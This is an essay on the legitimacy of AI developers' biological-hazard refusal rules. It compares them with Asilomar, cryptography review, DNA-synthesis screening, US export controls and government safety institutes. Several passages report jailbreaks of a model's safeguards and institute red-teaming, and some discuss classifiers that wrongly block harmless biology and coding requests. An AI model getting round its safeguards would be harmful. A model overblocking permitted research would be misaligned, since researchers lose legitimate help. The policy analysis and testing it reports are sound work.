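By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species, a technique they called *recombinant DNA*. In July that year Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. Scientists widely observed the pause, although nobody could enforce it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recalled in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the letter also called for an international meeting of "involved scientists".

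About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed almost unanimously that every such experiment needed containment, using both physical barriers and organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound institutions that received NIH funding and required local committees to review the work. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

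Critics objected more to who had written the rules than to the rules themselves. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the members of the committee responsible "were chosen for recognized scholarly competence". That competence was a good reason to trust them on containment, but a poor reason to let them decide which questions mattered. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private.

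Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents, most of them not scientists. After months of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions, and the council made those terms law in 1977. The residents judged the risk much as the experts had, but the research now had the authorisation of the community around the laboratory.

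### Sending papers to the code-breakers

In cryptography, the study of codes, the call for restraint came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Academic researchers began publishing powerful new methods in the 1970s, and the government caused an outcry when it tried to use secrecy orders against inventors. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group, including the NSA's lawyer, to look for a compromise.

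The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and so could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It instead proposed a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the NSA would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors could publish regardless of the panel's decision.

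In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Wallerstein counted about 46 papers reviewed this way. The NSA objected to two, and the parties settled both. George Davida, the only member to dissent, warned that a voluntary system could become a first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA was unhappy too, because a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through. Relations stayed tense, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the agency's reviews among the practices that had provoked conflict with academics.

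Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewers understood the subject. AI developers, by contrast, handle millions of conversations with users they have never met. They could still copy the appeal panel, at least for rejected applications to trusted-access programmes. Cryptographers could appeal to a partly independent body even though they were free to ignore the reviewers' decision, whereas biologists cannot ignore a classifier's decision and have no comparable appeal.

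### Bird flu and mirror bacteria

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without some details. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work to allow time for public discussion.

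The board wanted the full papers to reach only people with a legitimate need for them. Officials found no workable way to arrange this, which is one reason the board changed its mind in March. The vote on Fouchier's revised paper was 12 to 6. Both papers came out within three months. The 60-day pause lasted a year, and the researchers ended it themselves in January 2013, except in countries such as the United States, where national authorities had yet to set conditions.

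The pause bought time without settling much. The US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and officials were still arguing over the subject in 2026, when the White House issued another policy on high-risk research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that some research, including "dangerous gain-of-function research", is too risky to pursue at all. (*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.)

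In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to act earlier, warning in *Science* about *mirror bacteria* before anyone could build them. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use only one of each. A bacterium made of the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that it was safe. At least one of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

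Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. They still disagree about where to stop, because mirror-image molecules on their own may make useful drugs. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium yet, so scientists give up very little by holding back now. They will give up more once a laboratory comes close. AI developers missed the chance to set limits that early on biological hazards, because they wrote most of their hazard rules for models they had already built and wanted to sell.

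### Companies that refuse to sell DNA

Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which build it to the customer's sequence. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, delivered to a London house. Seven firms formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse, but also to lobby for regulation they considered sensible, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

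Five companies, some of them from the earlier group, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) on 19 November 2009. Together they made 80% of the world's synthesised genes, according to GEN, a biotechnology news magazine. Under their common protocol, a company checks every gene ordered against databases of dangerous organisms and the customer's name against government lists. If the sequence looks worrying, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it, or look further into the customer. Since 2017 members have promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

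The gene-therapy researcher in Brazil would probably do better with these companies than with Fable. Her virus causes no known disease and isn't on the lists, so a member would probably make the genes for the viral shells, while Fable hands requests about them to a weaker model. The Nigerian laboratory working on Lassa fever, which is a regulated virus, would have to answer questions about itself and its purpose. The firms' rule is much narrower than Anthropic's block because it applies only to listed organisms, and a person then examines the customer. But it also misses threats that aren't on the list. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works for a DNA maker, worries that AI can design sequences that don't resemble anything in the databases.

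The companies give refused customers no better remedy than AI developers do. When the US government wrote its first voluntary guidance in 2010, some commenters asked for a way to appeal denied orders. Officials rejected the idea because companies already reserved the right to refuse orders for many reasons. They treated refusals under a security rule as ordinary commercial refusals, even though the government itself was recommending the rule.

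The consortium's main weakness is that many firms haven't joined, though its members' screening also has gaps. It had 23 members by 2022. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) noted that firms had to show they could screen orders when they joined, but that the consortium never retested them. Members still provide most of the world's capacity, and they include the large Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. It also cites a test in which researchers posed as an invented organisation, and most of the suppliers tested, including consortium members, sent material that good screening should have stopped.

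Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Careful firms pay for the checks and sometimes lose the sale to a competitor that skips them, so the industry wants a law that binds everyone. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

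Binding rules are arriving slowly. On 5 November 2026 the White House announced that anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. A federal agency will test the suppliers' screening, and violators can lose their funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 18 years after the consortium began. It does not cover privately funded buyers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that these buyers do a quarter of US research on human pathogens. Bills in Congress would cover them, and the European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

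American rules will also affect buyers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that Americans buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that requirements for selling to them could affect roughly half of all orders. They see this as an advantage because it spreads screening without treaties. But a laboratory in Brazil, for example, would then be subject to a standard that American officials developed from the firms' own.

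### The cases compared

| Case | Who had to hold back | Who agreed | End date | Public rules afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939–40 | Physicists, in what they published | Most leading American and British physicists; Joliot refused in 1939 | None | Wartime government secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists doing certain experiments | Eleven signatories, then about 140 people at Asilomar | Until somebody assessed the hazards | NIH guidelines in 1976 |
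| Cryptography, early 1980s | Authors who chose to submit papers | Eight of nine study-group members | A trial with no fixed end | None; review stayed voluntary |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Flu researchers | 39 signatories | 60 days, extended to a year | US funding rules, revised several times |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Anyone who might try to build them | 38 authors | Until evidence shows that it is safe | A UNESCO committee's recommendation |
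| DNA orders, since 2009 | Customers worldwide | Five companies, later 23 or more | None | Voluntary US guidance in 2010; conditions on federal funding |
| Anthropic's biology block | Users worldwide | Anthropic alone | None | Governments mostly leave its scope to the company |

The first five groups mostly limited their own research and publications, and they bore many of the consequences: they lost credit for being first, delayed papers and abandoned projects. So their lack of a mandate troubled people less. Complaints grew when the decisions affected outsiders, as when Harvard's neighbours learned what its biologists planned.

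### Indonesia and the flu samples

Poor countries rarely get a say in such arrangements, but Indonesia demanded one in 2007. Countries had long sent flu viruses for free to laboratories in a World Health Organization (WHO) network, which passed them on to vaccine makers. Indonesia, which then had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending samples after it learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that her country was supplying viruses for vaccines that its people could not afford.

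Many public-health experts were alarmed, because holding back samples could delay the detection of a pandemic. But the refusal led to four years of talks between governments, and in May 2011 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use the network together pay half its running costs each year, and they sign contracts promising vaccines, medicines or other help in a pandemic. The framework covers physical samples much more clearly than the genetic sequences read from them, and governments have argued about sequences ever since.

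The scientists' own arrangements had produced nothing of this kind. Indonesia got it because it held something the others needed and had a government to bargain for it. Fouchier's ferret experiments then used an Indonesian strain, so the advisers who wanted to withhold his results were proposing to keep them from other researchers, including those in the country the virus came from.

Countries where Lassa or Nipah virus circulates can make a similar argument to AI developers, since biological models can learn from sequences their patients and laboratories supply. They have less bargaining power, because many of the sequences are already public. A fair exchange might guarantee their public-health laboratories vetted access to the models in return for samples and data.

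### What AI developers could take from this

A developer that appeals to Asilomar has to show that it is limiting itself. Some have, as when OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development. A rule that keeps customers from using a hazardous ability is different, because the developer can still use it and give it to partners it selects. Anthropic's staff, for example, keep their access to Mythos 5 when Fable 5 refuses a virologist. Breit's committee also passed withheld papers to a limited circle of physicists, but its members were holding back their own papers too.

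The DNA companies are a better comparison for AI developers, and their history supports private action in the short run. Governments had no screening rules in 2009, and waiting for them would have left most orders unchecked. But a public authority may not take over soon. NIH replaced the Asilomar principles with official rules in sixteen months because it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions. No agency pays for most of the biology questions that people ask chatbots, so AI developers will probably wait longer for official rules, as the DNA companies have.

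Private rules that last this long also shape the law that replaces them. The consortium found the government's November 2009 draft guidance largely consistent with its own protocol, and some people in the industry thought the final 2010 version was weaker than what firms already did. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening laws could favour the large companies that can comply most easily. An AI developer that helps write the first public rule on hazardous knowledge will have a similar advantage over smaller rivals, and over the biologists who have spent years working around its classifier.

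## How do state controls on exporting knowledge compare?

Makers of synthetic DNA waited more than a decade for binding rules, but governments have long restricted other hazardous knowledge through export controls. An American biologist needs a government licence to email a colleague in Nigeria an unpublished method for producing Lassa virus. She may also need one to explain the method to a Nigerian visitor in her laboratory.

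### What counts as an export

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates most dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover goods, software and *technology*, meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A drawing, a phone call or a demonstration can convey technology. For most items on its published control list, BIS controls only the information that gives the item its listed abilities, so a general account of how fermenters work needs no licence.

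Under United States law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a *deemed export*. A laboratory in Boston that shares such material with a French postdoctoral researcher must therefore follow the rules for exporting it to France. Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people with asylum count as Americans for this purpose.

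Most science falls outside these rules. The EAR do not apply to information that its owner has published without restricting its further circulation. They also exclude *fundamental research*, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national-security reasons. The exclusion covers the results but not every input, so a company's confidential process remains subject to the rules when a university uses it in research.

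Export law is much more permissive than a safety classifier in some of the cases discussed earlier. The gene-therapy researcher's virus isn't on the control list, so an American colleague could probably send unpublished predictions about its shell to her without a licence. Anthropic doesn't let the researcher in Shanghai use any of its models, but he could probably send her the predictions too, unless her institution is under specific restrictions. The bacterium that causes melioidosis is on the list, but export law doesn't restrict sending published methods for diagnosing the disease to the Brazilian hospital.

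When technology needs a licence, the person who wants to share it applies. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the government is supposed to decide within 90 days or refer the matter to the President. For biological items, officials ask whether the export would make a material contribution to chemical or biological weapons. This test resembles the developers' idea of uplift, except that officials apply it to a named recipient rather than to every possible user. If BIS intends to refuse, it normally tells the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and gives them 20 days to respond. A refused applicant can appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS. The foreign colleague who wants the information is usually not a party to the process.

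Many entries on the American list come from lists that groups of governments agree on. The Australia Group, whose members are 42 countries and the European Union, keeps common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment that could serve a weapons programme. Its members tell one another when they refuse an export and consult before approving an equivalent one. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers conventional arms and other dual-use technology. Each government writes the lists into its own law, because neither arrangement is a treaty. Brazil and China belong to neither group, so their governments have no vote on either list.

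### Security researchers and the 2013 controls

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control tools for creating, delivering or operating *intrusion software*, which evades a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine runs. They also agreed to control the technology for developing such software. Their main target was companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments.

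Security researchers objected that the technology clause also covered their ordinary work. A detailed report of a flaw, with code that proves someone could exploit it, is information that could help develop intrusion software. BIS proposed a strict American version in May 2015, and critics pointed out that an engineer might need a licence to warn a foreign software maker about a flaw criminals were already using. The proposal drew more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. BIS did not put it into force, and the US government went back to renegotiate.

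The American delegation took advice from practitioners, including Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of security flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American version took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work. The correction took more than eight years, but researchers could read the proposal and object before it applied to them. They cannot do this when a developer retrains a classifier.

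### What the courts have limited

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had used unclassified sources and interviews. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made such information secret no matter who wrote it. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He accepted that it was not a guide to building a bomb at home, but thought it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case that September after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court decided whether Warren was right.

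The other leading case concerned Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a mathematics student at Berkeley. The government told him he needed an export licence to publish the code. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals panel held that source code can be expression and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. They objected mainly to the procedure, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get a prompt court decision. The court withdrew the ruling later that year so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place, so the ruling is not binding.

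*Progressive* shows how far a judge may go in restricting publication when the feared harm is large enough, and *Bernstein* shows what a court may require of officials who impose restrictions. Neither case gives a clear answer when a company's AI model provides the information to someone abroad.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times beforehand and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, gave officials a report that its researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning.

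On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter in the early evening, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS can use to tell a single company, confidentially and immediately, that it needs a licence for something that didn't previously require one. Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

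Americans could still lawfully use both models, but a user's login location does not establish citizenship, so Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the public case for the government's position made by David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the flaws that Amazon found mattered less than what the model could do without its safeguards.

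Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The company understood it to consist essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which were minor, already known and detectable by other public models. Anthropic argued that recalling models for faults of this kind would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

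Anthropic later tested several weaker models on the same task, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that the models found the same flaws. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Moussouris, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Most of the public evidence favours Anthropic on this point, though most of it comes from Anthropic or people it consulted.

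Even if the government was right about the danger, nationality was a poor way to limit it. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order barred foreign engineers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The Commerce Department restricted access by nationality because export law gives it power over what foreigners receive but no comparable power over what Americans do at home.

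### Was answering a question an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The EAR allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

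Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible, but distinguished three things that Commerce might be controlling.

| What Commerce might control | How well export law fits | Whom the control would reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's trained parameters | Well, because they are the technology itself | Foreign staff who handle them; ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who receive such answers |
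| Any use of the running model | Poorly, because BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export | Every foreign user |

Commerce chose the last and widest of these. But BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, with no transfer of the technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it when Lutnick sent his letter. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have this power.

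The government's best reply is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology if a rival could rebuild the model from enough of its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because BIS does not count merely potential access as a release. BIS also does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from the program to its source code. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for widely available software. That argument is weaker, since the public could use Fable but nobody outside the company received a copy.

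These doubts also affect the state's mandate. American voters, through Congress, have authorised the Commerce Department to control exports. If answering a foreigner's question is not an export, the June order lacked even their authorisation.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the statute's requirements for consultation and public notice, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access. On 23 June an American company, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The company, some of whose programmers were Canadians working from Canada, claimed that losing Fable had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

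### How the order ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

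On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, which left Legion's lawsuit with little to overturn. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

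The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. In July, a programmer anywhere in the world might have got a weaker answer because the US government had objected to a jailbreak, although Anthropic issued the refusal. The government had broadened a private company's hazard rule without writing a rule of its own.

One person familiar with the events described them to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Other developers took notice, and foreign competitors saw an opportunity. According to Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls".

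Commerce has since tightened export controls, but mainly on computing hardware. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and four Asian countries, except to certain American-owned buyers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A Brazilian institute that wanted to run its own large model instead of depending on Anthropic might therefore need American permission for the chips.

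The same rule deleted the control-list entry that the Biden administration had added for the parameters of certain AI models. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule did not settle whether using a model from abroad is an export. Developers still have no published threshold for telling which future model might bring another letter.

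### Which system protects a foreign researcher better?

The table compares export control with a private refusal from the perspective of the researcher in Brazil. The June order shows how much of its usual procedure the state can skip by issuing an emergency letter.

| Point | State export control | Private refusal | Better for her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-maker | Commerce, usually with three other departments | The developer's own staff | State, because several bodies review an ordinary application |
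| Legal basis | Statute and published regulations | Ownership of the model and a contract | State, when officials stay within the statute |
| Exemptions | Published information and fundamental research, by general rule | Vetted access, if the company approves | State |
| Use of nationality | Central, even inside the United States | None for a blocked topic, though some vetted access is for US organisations only | Private |
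| Notice | Published lists; none for the June letter | About a month for policy changes; none required for a classifier | State for listed items, neither in an emergency |
| Reasons | Given to a licence applicant before refusal; few details in June | A notice that the model has changed, without the exact trigger | State in ordinary licensing |
| Appeal | Within Commerce, normally for the exporter | Some appeals against bans, usually none for a blocked question | Private for bans, neither for single refusals |
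| Court review | Narrow, but an American customer can sue | Mostly contract claims under the company's terms | State, if an American firm takes up her case |
| Reach | Can bind every American supplier, with criminal penalties | One company's products | Private, because she can try a rival |

State controls are better than developers' restrictions mainly in the procedural rights they provide, but many of those rights belong to the American exporter rather than the foreign customer. If BIS refuses a licence, the exporter learns the reasons and decides whether to appeal. Legion could go to court for its Canadian programmers because it was an American company that stood to lose business. These rights do little for a hospital in Brazil whose American supplier doesn't want to challenge the US government. Even the exporter's rights are limited, because Congress has excluded most export decisions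 from ordinary court review, leaving mainly claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

Exemptions protect a reader of published biology much more directly than licences do, because she doesn't need an official's approval. A developer could copy this by listing subjects its classifier will leave alone because the information is already public. The comparison is imperfect because a model can combine published facts into something more useful than any one of them, so the exemption would need to be drawn carefully, but it would still be worth having.

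The main advantage of private restrictions is their limited reach. If Fable refuses a researcher's question, she can still try another company's model. A government can cut her off from several companies at once and imprison suppliers who restore her access. An order based on nationality also gives her as little to rebut as a company's region block does.

A state does have a mandate that Anthropic and OpenAI lack. In November 2026 American voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress can question Lutnick, change the export statute or pass a proper licensing law. These steps would make the state answerable to Americans, who could lawfully have used Fable throughout June,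 but not to the foreigners the order was meant to restrict, who had no vote.

The Brazilian researcher's best chance of influencing export rules is through her own government. Brazil can raise an American rule with Washington, offer assurances about its laboratories, or seek to join the Australia Group and help write its control lists. Anthropic can choose to listen to Brazil's health ministry, but it has no comparable body for the ministry to join.

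## Do government safety institutes lend the firms' rules public authority?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let government scientists in Britain and the United States test some new models before release. The scientists look for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards. A hazard rule that government experts have checked may seem to carry some of the government's mandate.

A government can lend three things to a private rule. *Authorisation* means that a public body makes the decision or formally approves it. *Endorsement* means that public experts find the firm's judgement sound. *Oversight* means that a public body can make the firm change its decision. A medicines regulator supplies all three, since it licenses a drug, finds the evidence sound and can later withdraw the drug. A consumer magazine that recommends a kettle supplies only endorsement.

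### What the institutes do for developers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, was long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its old name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The announcements name neither Meta nor any Chinese developer, though CAISI has tested DeepSeek's open-weight models, which it can do without permission.

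NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model itself can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some tests can run in classified settings. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main subjects of the evaluations.

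Both institutes also test the safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes non-public tools and details of how the safeguards work, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a ChatGPT agent's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

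The British agreements add an exchange of information about threats. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and shares what it learns about emerging security risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months. It also covers Google's help with public services and schools, so the department that runs AISI hopes for other help from a company that AISI tests. Under its terms, taking part will not help or harm Google in later bids for government contracts.

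Neither institute can stop a release. The memorandum with Google DeepMind is "voluntary, not legally binding", and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* uses the same words. NIST says the American agreements aim for "voluntary product improvements". AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

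AISI also depends on the American government's goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint (*White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be clear-eyed about how permanent such access is (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

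### Does testing amount to endorsement?

These tests can support a developer's judgement that a model is dangerous, but they provide much less evidence about whether the developer's hazard rule is sensible. If CAISI finds that a model without safeguards gives real help with a pathogen, that is a reason for some restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction should cover most of virology. When the institutes test the safeguards, they look for dangerous requests that get through, and the published terms do not ask them to count harmless requests that the safeguards block.

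Outsiders also need to see the test results. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so a user who reads that the US government tested a model cannot tell whether the testers were satisfied. The AP also reports that the centre has no permanent head. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

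The strongest evidence that government bodies endorse the firms' rules comes from work on nuclear risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude for these risks in 2024. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from, for example, a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on invented conversations, because the agency could not share secrets and Anthropic would not share users' chats. In August 2025 the company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

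In those tests the classifier wrongly flagged no harmless conversations, which is encouraging but weak evidence about real users. If a test included 150 harmless conversations and the classifier flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic found mistakes after it deployed the classifier, when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons.

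Government experts helped define what this classifier looks for, which is more than the institutes do for biology. They had an unusually clear basis for doing so, because American law already treats nuclear weapon design as secret. Biologists publish most of what they know, and no agency has a comparable list of forbidden biological knowledge. Even for nuclear questions, Anthropic made the decision to use the classifier, so the NNSA strongly endorsed it but did not oversee it.

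### The June order and the choice of users

On 2 June 2026, President Trump moved the US government closer to the decisions by signing the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop a secret test of models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

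The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or approval for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes significant machinery behind the voluntary form. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House has said that it is not conducting oversight of AI models and has called such oversight government overreach.

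Choosing users jointly is the closest of these practices to authorisation, because officials help decide who gets an ability the public cannot have. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order sets no criteria for a trusted partner, and that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. The federation proposes that independent research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital officials leave out has no claim under it.

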